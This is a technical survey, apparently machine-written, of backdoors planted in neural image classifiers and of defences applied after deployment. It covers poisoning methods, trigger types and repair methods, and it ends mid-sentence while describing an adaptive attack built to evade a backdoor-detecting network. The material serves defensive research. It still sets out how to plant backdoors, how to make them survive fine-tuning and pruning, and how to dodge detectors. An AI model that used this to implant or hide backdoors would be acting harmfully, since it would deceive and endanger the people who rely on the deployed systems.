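# Detecting and Repairing Backdoors in Neural Classifiers After Deployment

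## Backdoored classifiers and what a defender has after release

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as types of traffic sign, names of people, or the digits 0 to 9. Nearly all image classifiers are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, learned in training. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in such a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or transformation, called the trigger. The network classifies ordinary inputs about as well as a network with no backdoor, but when the trigger is present it returns a label that the attacker chose beforehand.

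The problem exists because few users train a network from scratch. Training takes large labelled datasets and a lot of computing, so companies pay someone else to do it or download a finished network and adapt it, which lets outsiders set the weights. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor and that both third-party and in-house models are exposed, though Microsoft had not seen attackers use the method.

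Much of the research is about finding or removing the backdoor before the network is deployed. A smaller body of work covers defense after deployment, when attackers begin to use their triggers on the classifier. The defender can then learn things that no test before release could have revealed.

### How a backdoor gets in

The standard example is a stop sign with a sticky note on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) acted as a dishonest training company. They took pictures of stop signs from a dataset of US traffic signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained a sign detector on these pictures along with the ordinary ones. They didn't change the design of the network, since the customer usually specifies it, so the backdoor is entirely in the weights.

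The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. Gu and his co-authors then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A customer who tests the yellow-square version of this network on clean pictures sees 89.3% accuracy and has no reason to reject it. A second version, with a flower as its trigger, averaged 90.2%, slightly better than the network without a backdoor. No minimum accuracy requirement can catch that, and a bigger test set doesn't help, because the test pictures contain no triggers and so measure only the behaviour that the attacker deliberately preserved. The yellow-square version did lose accuracy on clean speed-limit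 signs, falling from 88.3% to 82.9%. But the customer couldn't notice this drop without a backdoor-free network for comparison, and wouldn't have one, because a customer who did would have no need to buy another.

Adapting a backdoored network to a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

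An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an insider who can only add a few pictures to somebody else's training set. About 50 mislabelled faces among some 600,000 gave a face-recognition system a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. In that case the trainer is honest and releases a backdoored network without knowing it. A third method is to alter the weights of a finished network directly, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists alongside data poisoning.

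### The attacks that defenders test against

Attackers have moved well beyond stickers, and experiments on defences refer to the main kinds of attack by name:

- Fixed patch: the BadNets method. The same small pattern goes onto every picture, for instance a 3 × 3 black-and-white grid in one corner.
- Blended image: the attacker mixes a second image faintly into the whole picture. Each pixel becomes (1 − α) times its old value plus α times the pattern's value; *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) sets α at 0.2.
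- Colour filter: the attacker recolours the whole picture, as a photo app does. *FreeEagle* (2023) classes this apart from patches and blends because a filter changes the pixels differently in each picture.
- Warping: the attacker bends the picture slightly along a fixed, smooth field. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, showed such pictures to people, who took 38.6% of them for genuine, against 8.7% for pictures with a patch.
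- Input-dependent trigger: a second network draws a different trigger for each picture. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained their classifier to ignore a trigger made for some other picture, and on a ten-class dataset it still gave the right label to 88% of pictures carrying a borrowed trigger.
- Several triggers: one network responds to more than one. Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *NNoculation*, gave a face recogniser three (lipstick, eyebrow highlighter and sunglasses), in one version with a shared target label and in another with a label for each. They also built a backdoor that needs a red square and a yellow triangle together and ignores either one alone.
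- All-to-all: the wrong label depends on the true one. Gu and his co-authors made a digit classifier turn every triggered 3 into a 4, every 4 into a 5, and so on. The simpler arrangement, all-to-one, sends every triggered picture to a single label.

The last item describes the labels rather than the trigger's appearance, so an attacker can combine it with any of the patterns above.

### Three measurements

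Clean accuracy is the percentage of ordinary inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the percentage of triggered inputs (inputs at test time that carry the trigger) to which it gives the attacker's chosen label. Accuracy on triggered inputs is the percentage of those same inputs to which it gives their true label. In symbols, let f be the classifier, x a picture with true label y, T(x) the same picture with the trigger added, and t(y) the label the attacker wants, which in an all-to-one attack is the same for every y. Then:

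- clean accuracy is the share of pictures with f(x) = y;
- attack success rate is the share with f(T(x)) = t(y);
- accuracy on triggered inputs is the share with f(T(x)) = y.

A network can avoid the attacker's label and still be wrong, so the last two are not simply opposites. Suppose a tester puts the sticker on 1,000 stop signs and tries the original network (the suspect one, as received) and two repaired versions. The numbers in this example are invented.

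| Network | Labelled "speed limit" | Labelled "stop" | Labelled something else | Attack success rate | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 950 | 30 | 20 | 95% | 3% |
| Repair A | 20 | 930 | 50 | 2% | 93% |
| Repair B | 20 | 550 | 430 | 2% | 55% |

The two repairs do equally well on attack success rate, but a car running repair B would miss almost half of the stop signs with stickers on them.

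In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that the two rates add up to at most 100%. This holds if the tester leaves out pictures that truly belong to the attacker's target class, because their right label is also the attacker's label. They use the shortfall from 100% to judge how well a defence recovers the true label. Across four datasets, the shortfall grew as the number of classes rose from 10 to 43 to 100 to 200, which they explain by the right label being harder to recover when there are more classes.

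Their explanation is probably incomplete. With the same architecture, their normally trained networks scored about 94% and 98% on the two datasets with the fewest classes, but 71% and 58% on the other two. A network that misclassifies 42% of clean images is unlikely to do better on images with the trigger, whatever the defence. The 43-class dataset is better evidence for their explanation, because the shortfall was larger there than on the 10-class dataset even though clean accuracy was higher.

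Accuracy on triggered inputs is most informative when compared with clean accuracy, which is roughly its upper limit. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. Veldanda and her co-authors report clean accuracy and attack success rate. An attack success rate near zero shows that the repaired classifier rarely predicts the attacker's label on triggered inputs, but not how often it predicts the true one.

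### What the defender holds, before and after

Most work on repair after release assumes much the same threat model, meaning what the attacker and defender each have and can do. The one in *NNoculation* is typical. The attacker controls the training and delivers a backdoored network. The defender has the network, including its weights, and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images for checking that it performs as advertised. The defender doesn't have the training data, so can't search it for poisoned images, such as stop signs with stickers on them.

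The defender also has too little clean data to train an equally accurate replacement. In Veldanda and colleagues' face-recognition experiments, the clean set held nine pictures for each of 1,283 people, and a network trained from scratch on those alone would have been 17% less accurate.

After release, the defender also gains the stream of inputs that users and attackers send. These inputs have no labels, and the defender is not told which of them carry a trigger or what fraction do (the triggered share).

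Assumptions about the defender's resources vary more. Veldanda and colleagues set no limit on computation and let the defender retrain the network. Ahlers and colleagues forbid any change to the weights and any heavy computation while the system runs. By default, their defender has 100 clean images and can read the network's internal activations as it processes an input. A method that works in the first setting may be unusable in the second.

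Before release, the attacker has a large advantage because the trigger could be anything that doesn't occur in the defender's clean pictures. Even a tiny sticker, such as a 3 × 3 patch on a 32 × 32 colour picture, has 27 colour values with 256 levels each. That makes about 10^65 possible patterns, each of which could go in any of 900 positions. Blends, filters and warps add more possibilities.

A search doesn't have to find the exact trigger pattern, since a similar one may also activate the backdoor. Trigger inversion (searching for a trigger by optimising against the network alone) relies on this. But the searcher still has to make assumptions about the trigger, commonly that it is small or that it leads to a single label. An attacker can read about these assumptions and choose a large filter or an all-to-all attack instead.

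After release, an attacker who wants the wrong label has to send the trigger, so the defender receives inputs that contain it, whatever its size or shape. Veldanda et al. build their method on this observation and argue that catching even a fraction of the triggered inputs narrows the search for the trigger considerably. For example, if the trigger is a yellow square sticker, photographs of fifty stop signs on different streets will differ in nearly everything except the sticker. The argument is weaker for an input-dependent trigger, because the defender would have to learn a rule for drawing triggers instead of one pattern.

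It also assumes some way of telling which inputs to look at. One way is to find inputs on which the original network disagrees with a patched network, a copy retrained to weaken any backdoor.

### Reject, correct or repair

Once a system has flagged an input as suspicious, the defender can do three things about it.

Rejecting a flagged input means giving no answer or passing the input to a person. This suits a face-recognition door lock, which can keep the door shut until a guard comes, but every false alarm turns away an honest person. Correcting the input means returning what should be its true label, whether or not the network changes. Repairing means changing the weights so that the trigger stops working on later inputs. A defender can combine these responses. The system in *NNoculation* answers a flagged input with the patched network's label and stores the input for a later repair.

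Some systems can't simply reject an input. Ahlers et al. give the example of a car whose classifier meets a traffic sign with an adversarial sticker. The car can't ignore the sign, and it can't stop in the road while a slow defence runs. If the classifier returns nothing for a stop sign, the attack has mostly succeeded. The car needs the true label at once, so a defence should be judged here by its accuracy on triggered inputs, and a low attack success rate is not enough. Correction is needed even if the model is later repaired, because the first triggered signs arrive while the original weights are still running.

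## Making a patched copy of the suspect network

The defender has no trustworthy classifier to compare with the original network, so they have to make one from the original. A network trained from scratch on the clean pictures was 17% less accurate in the face-recognition case, and would disagree with the original on about one in six ordinary pictures even without an attack. The patched copy has to keep nearly all of the original's accuracy on clean inputs while losing some of the backdoor, so that the two networks agree on most ordinary inputs and a disagreement suggests a trigger.

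The patched copy can keep part of the backdoor, because at this stage it is only used to expose triggered inputs. Veldanda and colleagues patched a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and the copy still gave the attacker's label to 35% of triggered pictures. That rate would be too high for a final repair, but the original network gave that label to nearly all triggered pictures, so the two networks disagree on about 65% of them. The defender needs 200 pictures in quarantine (the store of flagged inputs) before learning the trigger, and about 310 triggered pictures would supply them. If the copy still gave the attacker's label to 98% of triggered pictures, the defender would need more than 10,000, and false alarms would fill the quarantine long before that.

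### Retraining with noise and a high learning rate

The first stage of *NNoculation* uses only the original network and the clean validation pictures:

1. Copy each validation picture, choose a fixed fraction of its pixels at random, and replace them with random values from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on mid-grey. The noisy picture keeps its true label. The fraction runs from 10% to 60% in steps of 10.
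2. Starting from the original weights, retrain on the clean and noisy pictures together. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, starts at the value used to train the original and goes up from there.
3. Do this for every combination of noise level and learning rate, and keep one of the resulting networks.

The noise is a substitute for a trigger that the defender hasn't seen. Veldanda and colleagues got the idea from Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method. Even when given the attacker's target label, Neural Cleanse sometimes recovered only small pieces of the trigger, but retraining on those pieces still lowered the attack success rate. Random noise might therefore overlap with enough of the trigger to help too. Noise also forces the network to classify a sign from the remaining pixels, which should make it rely less on any single patch.

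The high learning rate deals with a different problem, which Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, studied in ordinary fine-tuning (a short spell of further training on clean pictures). They drew a straight line from the original weights θ₀ through the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and tested networks along it:

θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀), with t from 0 to 2.

Between t = 0 and t = 1, clean accuracy improved, but three of the four attacks kept working. Somewhat beyond t = 1, the attacks' success rate fell steeply while clean accuracy hardly changed. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

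Their explanation is that the attacker's training leaves θ₀ at a minimum of the backdoor loss, which measures how badly the network does at giving the attacker's label. The slope is zero at a minimum, so the loss rises with the square of the distance travelled:

L(θ(t)) − L(θ₀) ≈ (t²/2) dᵀHd, where d = θ₁ − θ₀ and H is the matrix of second derivatives at θ₀.

Moving the weights a short distance therefore leaves the backdoor almost intact. An attacker can exploit this by training the network into a flatter minimum, where H is small. When Wei and colleagues did this with a fixed-patch backdoor, fine-tuning left attack success at 71%, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary version of the backdoor.

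Raising the learning rate is the simplest way to move the network's weights further during fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), fine-tuning at the small rate used in training left attack success high after 100 passes through the data, while a rate of 0.1 removed the backdoor almost immediately. But raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.3 cut clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1% in one case. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that large initial learning rates speed up removal, but only for a strongly convex loss. Such a loss has only one minimum, so enough clean training always reaches the same backdoor-free weights. A neural network's loss has many minima, and fine-tuning can settle in one that keeps the backdoor.

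### Choosing a setting by grid search

The defender can't measure attack success before seeing the trigger, and so has to choose among the retrained networks by clean accuracy alone. The rule is to disturb the network as much as the accuracy budget allows. Veldanda and colleagues illustrate it with a traffic-sign classifier whose trigger is a photo filter. The original scores 91.34% on validation pictures and they allow a drop of 3 points, so a retrained network needs at least 88.34%. These are the validation accuracies, with the qualifying ones in bold:

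| Learning rate | 10% of pixels replaced | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | **92.55** | **93.30** | **93.39** | **92.09** | **92.46** | **93.58** |
| 0.003 | 86.79 | 88.27 | **88.46** | **90.41** | **89.02** | **88.46** |
| 0.004 | 85.30 | 87.53 | 85.30 | 86.04 | 87.06 | **88.46** |
| 0.005 | 81.86 | 80.00 | 87.72 | 81.39 | 82.13 | 86.13 |
| 0.006 | 83.90 | 81.48 | 83.72 | 82.41 | 83.62 | 84.65 |

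The defender first chooses the largest learning rate at which any network qualifies, which is 0.004, and then the highest noise level that qualifies at that rate. Only the 60% network qualifies at 0.004, at 88.46%.

The chosen network qualifies by 0.12 points, which is fewer than five pictures in a validation set of about 3,900. With an allowance of 2.8 points instead of 3, the same rule would have picked a rate of 0.003 and 50% noise. The choice is therefore sensitive to small changes, and accuracy doesn't fall smoothly as the settings get harsher. On separate test pictures, the chosen network scored 93.26% and the original scored 95.08%, a smaller drop than on the validation set.

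The loss of accuracy was larger for other networks. Across nine backdoored networks, the first stage lowered clean accuracy on test pictures by 1.8 to 4.1 points, and five of them lost more than the 3 points allowed.

### How much of the backdoor goes, and whether it matters

Attack success after the first stage varied widely between attacks. It fell to 0% for the all-to-all attack on handwritten digits, 3% for the photo filter, 4% for the trigger that combines two shapes, and 13% for a sticky note on German traffic signs. It stayed above 30% for the lipstick and sunglasses triggers when each was a network's only trigger. The worst case was a red square on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where attack success fell from 100% to 43%.

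An attacker who expects this defence could add noise to the training pictures. Veldanda and colleagues tried this on eight of the networks. Attack success after the first stage rose substantially only for the two-shape trigger, from 4% to 26%.

They also removed parts of the first stage to see which were needed. Each cell below gives attack success after the first stage, then after the whole defence, which includes repair on triggers learned from flagged inputs.

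| First stage | Sunglasses | Lipstick | Sticky note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise and raised learning rate | 35.22% → 0% | 32.34% → 0% | 13.37% → 0% |
| Raised learning rate only | 75.29% → 1.01% | 74.49% → 24.17% | 36.79% → 0% |
| Noise only | 71.71% → 1.26% | 24.30% → 0% | 38.73% → 0% |
| Neither | 98.14% → 4.82% | 89.91% → 14.52% | 98.34% → 74.54% |

For sunglasses and the sticky note, the combination did much better than either part alone. But for lipstick, noise at the original learning rate lowered attack success more than the full method did and kept slightly more clean accuracy. Preferring the largest learning rate is a reasonable heuristic for weakening a backdoor, but it won't always find the best network.

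The bottom row undermines one of the paper's claims. Veldanda and colleagues write that their online repair is effective even when the first stage doesn't significantly reduce attack success, and so can follow any pre-release defence. The sunglasses result partly supports this, although clean accuracy fell from 97.89% to 85.09%. But for the sticky-note trigger, the first stage left attack success at 98.34%, and online repair reduced it only to 74.54%.

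The first stage did about equally badly in both cases, so attack success after that stage doesn't predict the final result by itself. One likely reason the final results differed is that sunglasses always sit in the same part of a face, while the sticky note appeared in different places on the sign, which would make the note harder to learn from a few examples in a mostly clean quarantine.

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that the first stage can be mediocre but shouldn't leave the backdoor nearly untouched. Counting the paper's tests with smaller validation sets, the first stage left attack success between 65% and 76% in six cases. The whole defence brought it below 12% in five of them and to 24% in the sixth, the lipstick case. These are mostly single runs on three or four networks, so they show only roughly how weak the first stage can be.

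### Fine-pruning

A defender can also weaken a backdoor by removing the neurons that carry it. Gu and his co-authors had noticed in *BadNets* that triggered pictures activated neurons that stayed dormant on clean ones. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) based a defence on this observation. The defender runs clean pictures through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the most dormant. The defender stops when clean accuracy drops below a set level, then fine-tunes the network, which recovers some of the lost accuracy.

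Pruning and fine-tuning both matter. Fine-tuning changes only weights that affect the output on clean pictures, so it doesn't change a dormant backdoor neuron. On a speech recogniser with a 77% attack success rate, fine-tuning alone reduced the rate to 44%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 2%.

An attacker can respond to pruning by putting the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also use. Liu and colleagues did this by pruning a network, training the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restoring the pruned ones as decoys. On their face recogniser, pruning alone stopped the attack only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-pruning still reduced attack success to 0%. Its pruning step removed only decoys, but its fine-tuning step could change the backdoor neurons because clean pictures activated them.

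Fine-pruning worked less well for Veldanda and colleagues. Several of their networks also used the same neurons for clean and triggered inputs, and pruning those neurons reduced accuracy by more than retraining could restore. The two results are compatible if these networks had no decoys to absorb the pruning, and it removed neurons the classifier needed. For the two-shape trigger, fine-pruning left 42% attack success and lowered clean accuracy from 87.71% to 78.77%, while noise and a high learning rate left 4% attack success and 83.60% clean accuracy. Fine-pruning was more effective against the lipstick attack, cutting its success to under 2%, compared with 32% after the first stage of *NNoculation*, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 2.4 points more.

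### Newer sources for the patched copy

Newer methods aim to finish the repair before release, which is more than the defender needs here. Plain fine-tuning would often be good enough if it were reliable. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found that, against a fixed-patch trigger, fine-tuning left 1.5% attack success in a setup where 10% of the training pictures were poisoned and 37% in another where 5% were. Similarly, *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that fine-tuning generally worked at poisoning rates of 10% or more and failed at 5% or less. A copy with 37% attack success could still expose most triggered inputs, but the defender doesn't know the poisoning rate and can't tell a 37% case from a 98% one.

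Wei and colleagues' own method, D3, is a stronger candidate. It moves the weights of the network's linear layers as far as possible from their original values, with a penalty whenever the loss on clean pictures exceeds a limit. It also holds the overall size of those weights constant, because scaling them up would add distance without changing any predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, D3 reduced attack success to at most 1.3% for patch, blend, warp, input-dependent and low-frequency triggers, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.2 points. It reduced attack success to 1.2% for the flattened backdoor that fine-tuning had failed to remove. In the same study, attack success after fine-pruning was 1% for the warp trigger but 99% for the blend trigger.

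D3 looks like a worse choice for networks with more classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, applied it to a 100-class network with an input-dependent trigger. Overall clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by about 25 points. Such a patched copy would pass the grid search's accuracy test, then disagree with the original on many ordinary pictures of that class and fill the quarantine with them. The defender can check accuracy for each class separately, but nine pictures per person allow only a rough estimate.

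Unlearning methods build disturbances that act like triggers and train the network to ignore them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that their method, BI-BAU, kept attack success low on every attack they tried, including some in which clean and backdoor features overlap. The other methods they tested, including earlier unlearning methods, largely failed against attacks with this overlap. BI-BAU lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.31 points on average, more than the 3 points that *NNoculation* allows. The larger drop means more false alarms, but the patched copy reacts to fewer kinds of trigger.

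These defences can reduce clean accuracy even if the network has no backdoor. Xu and colleagues ran the same defences on networks trained almost identically but without an effective backdoor, and most of the defences reduced accuracy by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU, an earlier unlearning method). Fine-pruning reduced it by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that I-BAU and a method based on distillation reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to nearly zero at their default settings.

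A search over settings that requires a minimum clean accuracy would reject those networks, and most of these methods could use such a search. But published results often come from settings that a defender couldn't have chosen. Song and colleagues first discard every repaired network with more than 10% attack success, which can only be measured with triggered pictures. The usual threshold for ANP, a method that prunes unusually sensitive neurons, also depends on attack success. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with a rule that doesn't, the clean accuracy lost to ANP on a network without a backdoor rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

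## Flagging inputs on which two networks disagree

In *NNoculation*, the defender deploys the patched network alongside the original and sends every input to both. The system always returns the patched network's label, and it quarantines any input on which the two networks disagree.

The system always returns the patched network's label, and the original network only affects which inputs the defender keeps. Until the first repair, the system has the same clean accuracy and attack success rate as the patched network alone. Running the original network takes extra computation, but it lets the defender collect examples of the trigger.

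*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes CleanGen, which applies a similar rule to language models. It compares a suspect model with a reference model and substitutes the reference model's output where the suspect model gives some words a disproportionately high probability.

### The four cases

| Input | The networks agree | The networks disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | The system returns the shared label, which is usually right. | False alarm: a clean picture enters the quarantine. |
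| Triggered | Miss: the trigger works on both networks or on neither. | Catch: a triggered picture enters the quarantine. |

If the trigger works on neither network, the attack fails and the defender only misses the chance to collect an example of a triggered input. If it works on both, the system returns the attacker's label and does not record the input.

These misses may also bias the quarantine. Suppose a sticky note still fools the patched network when placed near the edge of a sign, but not in the middle. The quarantine would then contain only signs with the note in the middle, and a defender who learned the trigger from them might not learn that it still works near the edge.

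### How pure the quarantine is

Veldanda and colleagues argue that disagreements will come mostly from triggered inputs because the two networks have similar accuracy on clean inputs. Whether this is true depends on the share of all inputs that carry a trigger. They give no formula for quarantine purity (the fraction of quarantined inputs that carry a trigger), so the calculation here is not theirs, though it uses their measurements.

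Let p be the triggered share, a and b the attack success rates on the original and patched networks, and d the fraction of clean inputs on which the networks disagree. Out of N inputs, pN carry the trigger. The original network gives the attacker's label to apN of them and the patched network to bpN. If every triggered input that works on the patched network also works on the original, the networks disagree on p(a − b)N triggered inputs. They also disagree on (1 − p)dN clean ones. Therefore:

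purity = p(a − b) / [p(a − b) + (1 − p)d]

For the face recogniser with the sunglasses trigger, a is 99.98% and b is 35.22%. The paper doesn't report d, the disagreement rate on clean pictures, but the clean accuracies of 97.89% and 94.18% put it between 3.71% and 7.93%. It is at least the difference between the two accuracies, and at most the sum of the two error rates, because the networks can't disagree on a picture that both classify correctly.

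| Triggered share | Purity | Inputs needed to quarantine 200 | Successful attacks in that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8–15% | 2,350–4,600 | 8–16 |
| 4% | 25–42% | 1,960–3,250 | 28–46 |
| 20% | 67–81% | 1,040–1,260 | 73–88 |

The higher number in each range goes with the lowest possible d. With fewer false alarms, a larger share of the quarantined inputs carry the trigger, but the quarantine takes longer to fill, so more attacks succeed in the meantime. The calculation assumes that there is only one trigger, that the share of inputs carrying it stays constant, and that the inputs resemble the test pictures.

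Even with the lowest possible d, most of the quarantine is clean until the triggered share passes 5.4%. Most of Veldanda and colleagues' experiments use a share of 20%, which favours the rule. When they varied the share for the sunglasses attack, the whole defence reduced attack success to almost zero once the share exceeded 4%. At that point the quarantine was probably less than half triggered, so the later stages can evidently tolerate many clean pictures.

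Two networks with similar clean accuracy can still have a high d. If each misclassifies a different 10% of pictures, they are equally accurate but disagree on 20% of them. This matters most for difficult tasks, where both networks make many mistakes. The original and patched ImageNet networks scored 71.88% and 69.14%, a gap of 2.74 points, but d could be far larger. With a triggered share of 4%, purity is 46% if d equals the gap and 19% if d is 10%.

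A defender can estimate d by holding some clean pictures out of the retraining and counting disagreements on them. They can also observe the alarm rate q, the fraction of all incoming inputs that the rule flags. False alarms make up at most a fraction d of all inputs, so purity is at least 1 − d/q. For example, if q is 16% and d is 3.7%, at least about 77% of the quarantined inputs contain the trigger.

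This check is much less useful for a rare trigger. When 1% of inputs carry the trigger, the sunglasses attack raises the alarm rate from 3.7% to about 4.3%. An estimate of d from 1,000 held-out pictures has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is as large as the increase.

The formula also applies to other detectors if you replace a − b with the detector's hit rate and d with its false-alarm rate. One example is the method in *Backdoor Defense via Test Time Detecting and Repairing* (2024), which picks triggered pictures out of a mixed batch and then uses them to repair the network.

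An attacker with several triggers can hold one back until after the first repair. Veldanda and colleagues tested this on a face recogniser, using lipstick and eyebrow highlighter as triggers first and sunglasses later. They retrained both networks at each repair and redeployed them as a pair, so the disagreement rule kept running. The sunglasses trigger's attack success rate was 6.67% after the first repair and 0% after the second. This approach works in general only if the repaired networks respond differently to a trigger they have not yet been repaired against.

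### BaDExpert: a network that keeps the backdoor

The disagreement rule misses triggers that survive patching. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by also training a network, called the backdoor expert, to lose its ability to do the normal task but keep the backdoor. If the expert gives an input the same label as the original network, the input is suspicious, because the expert should no longer classify ordinary pictures correctly.

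For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the recipe is:

1. Copy the original network. Give every picture in a small clean set a wrong label by moving its label one class along, so that class 3 becomes class 4 and the last class becomes the first.
2. Train the copy on these pictures for one pass, with a learning rate of 0.0001. The result is the backdoor expert.
3. Make a second copy of the original and fine-tune it on the same pictures with their correct labels. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls to a tenth of its value every two passes, for ten passes in all. The result is a patched network.
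4. When an input arrives, take the original network's label and look up how much confidence the expert and the patched network each give to that label.

Step 2 needs a small learning rate. Fine-tuning at a low rate often fails to remove a backdoor, which is a problem for repair but useful here. Training on the wrong labels directly degrades the normal task, but it has little effect on the backdoor because the pictures contain no triggers. At the small rate, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 50 points and attack success hardly changed. At a rate of 0.001, both fell to about zero.

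It isn't fully clear why the backdoor lasts longer. Xie and colleagues cite a theoretical result that training makes a model forget clean examples faster than poisoned ones, but the result is for a simplified linear model. Their experiments give broader support, since the effect appeared in three datasets and several architectures, and with random wrong labels as well as shifted ones.

### Combining the two signals

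Let ŷ be the original network's label for an input x. Let E be the expert's confidence in ŷ and P the patched network's confidence in ŷ. The basic score is

S = P / E,

and the system rejects the input if S is at or below a threshold. A triggered input should have a low P and a high E, so its score is low.

Suppose the original network labels a stop sign with a sticker "speed limit". If E is 0.98 and P is 0.05, the score is about 0.05. For a clean speed-limit sign with E at 0.10 and P at 0.90, the score is 9. (These numbers are invented.)

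The justification for using a ratio comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. If P and E were the true likelihoods of the label for clean and triggered inputs, no other test could catch more triggered inputs at the same false-alarm rate. Neural networks' confidences are rarely that accurate, so Xie and colleagues use a modified score in practice:

S′ = min{ P / (γE), (1 − E) / max(γ − P, 10⁻⁸) }, with γ = 0.5.

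The score is low if P is small compared with E, or if E is close to 1 while P is below 0.5. It therefore flags more inputs on which one network behaves as expected and the other's behavior is less clear.

On CIFAR-10, the defender had 2,000 clean images and faced 12 attacks, including patches, blends, warps and input-dependent triggers. Xie and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 50%. BaDExpert averaged 99.0% and never fell below 96.1%. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, average attack success fell from 97.2% to 5.1%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The highest remaining attack success rate was 16.3%, for an input-dependent trigger.

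Results were similar on larger tasks. On German traffic signs, average attack success fell to 2.0%. On ImageNet, with about six clean pictures per class, attack success was at most 4.9% in five tests, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

These attack success rates count a rejected input as a stopped attack, so they are more relevant to a door lock, which can stay shut when an input is rejected, than to a self-driving car, which must still decide what to do.

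The expert adds most when the patched network is poor. Xie and colleagues replaced their patched network with ones from four other repair methods and measured detection with and without the expert, averaged over the 12 attacks:

| Source of the patched network | AUROC without the expert | AUROC with the expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-pruning | 58.6% | 96.3% |
| MOTH, which uses trigger inversion | 80.5% | 96.6% |
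| Neural Cleanse | 88.6% | 98.7% |
| NAD, which uses distillation | 97.0% | 98.8% |

For the fixed-patch trigger, the fine-pruned network alone scored 10.1%, much worse than guessing, because the trigger still made it confident in the attacker's label. Adding the expert raised the score to 100%. But for an input-dependent trigger, the expert raised the score only from 8.3% to 66.6%, so it can't always compensate when fine-pruning fails.

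BaDExpert's patched network would do badly under the simple disagreement rule. With 2,000 clean pictures, it recovers to only about 80% accuracy, against the original's 94%, so the two would disagree on at least 14% of clean pictures. Using confidence scores avoids most of these false alarms. With a warp trigger, BaDExpert caught more than 97% of triggered pictures and wrongly flagged under 1% of clean ones. By the purity formula, about 49% of the quarantined inputs would be triggered if 1% of all inputs were, rising to 80% at a 4% share and 96% at a 20% share. This quarantine would be much purer than in the sunglasses case, although the dataset and trigger were different.

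The method works less well with fewer clean images. Against a blended trigger, AUROC was 95.1% with 400 clean images, 91.2% with 200 and 72.9% with 100. The patched network is the main reason. On its own, it fell below 90% with fewer than 1,000 images, while the expert alone stayed near 95% at every size tested, the smallest being 200.

*Expose Before You Defend* (2024) also develops the idea of unlearning the normal task. Its "exposed" network is meant to give the attacker's target label to every input, with or without a trigger. This could reveal the target class in an all-to-one attack, but flagging inputs on which the exposed and deployed networks agree would also flag every clean picture of that class. An all-to-all attack has no single target label to reveal.

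### Attackers who know about the second network

An attacker can try to make the backdoor depend on the normal task, so that forgetting the task also damages the backdoor. An all-to-all attack does this, because the attacker's label depends on the true one. Xie and colleagues found that AUROC fell to 95.5% for this attack and to 97.5% for a backdoor that works only on pictures from one class. They also tested "natural" backdoors, which are patterns that a network trained only on clean data happens to respond to, and AUROC was 92.3%.

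Using a fainter trigger after release didn't help the attacker much. When Xie and colleagues reduced a blended trigger's opacity from 20% to 10%, detection AUROC fell from 99.2% to 94.4%, but attack success fell from 90.6% to 5.0%.

A more serious attack exploits the fact that the attacker supplied the original network and can build a backdoor expert from it. The attacker then searches for a new trigger that works on the original but not on the expert. The trigger consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which gives each pixel an opacity between 0 and 1:

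x* = (1 − m)x + mΔ

The search minimises

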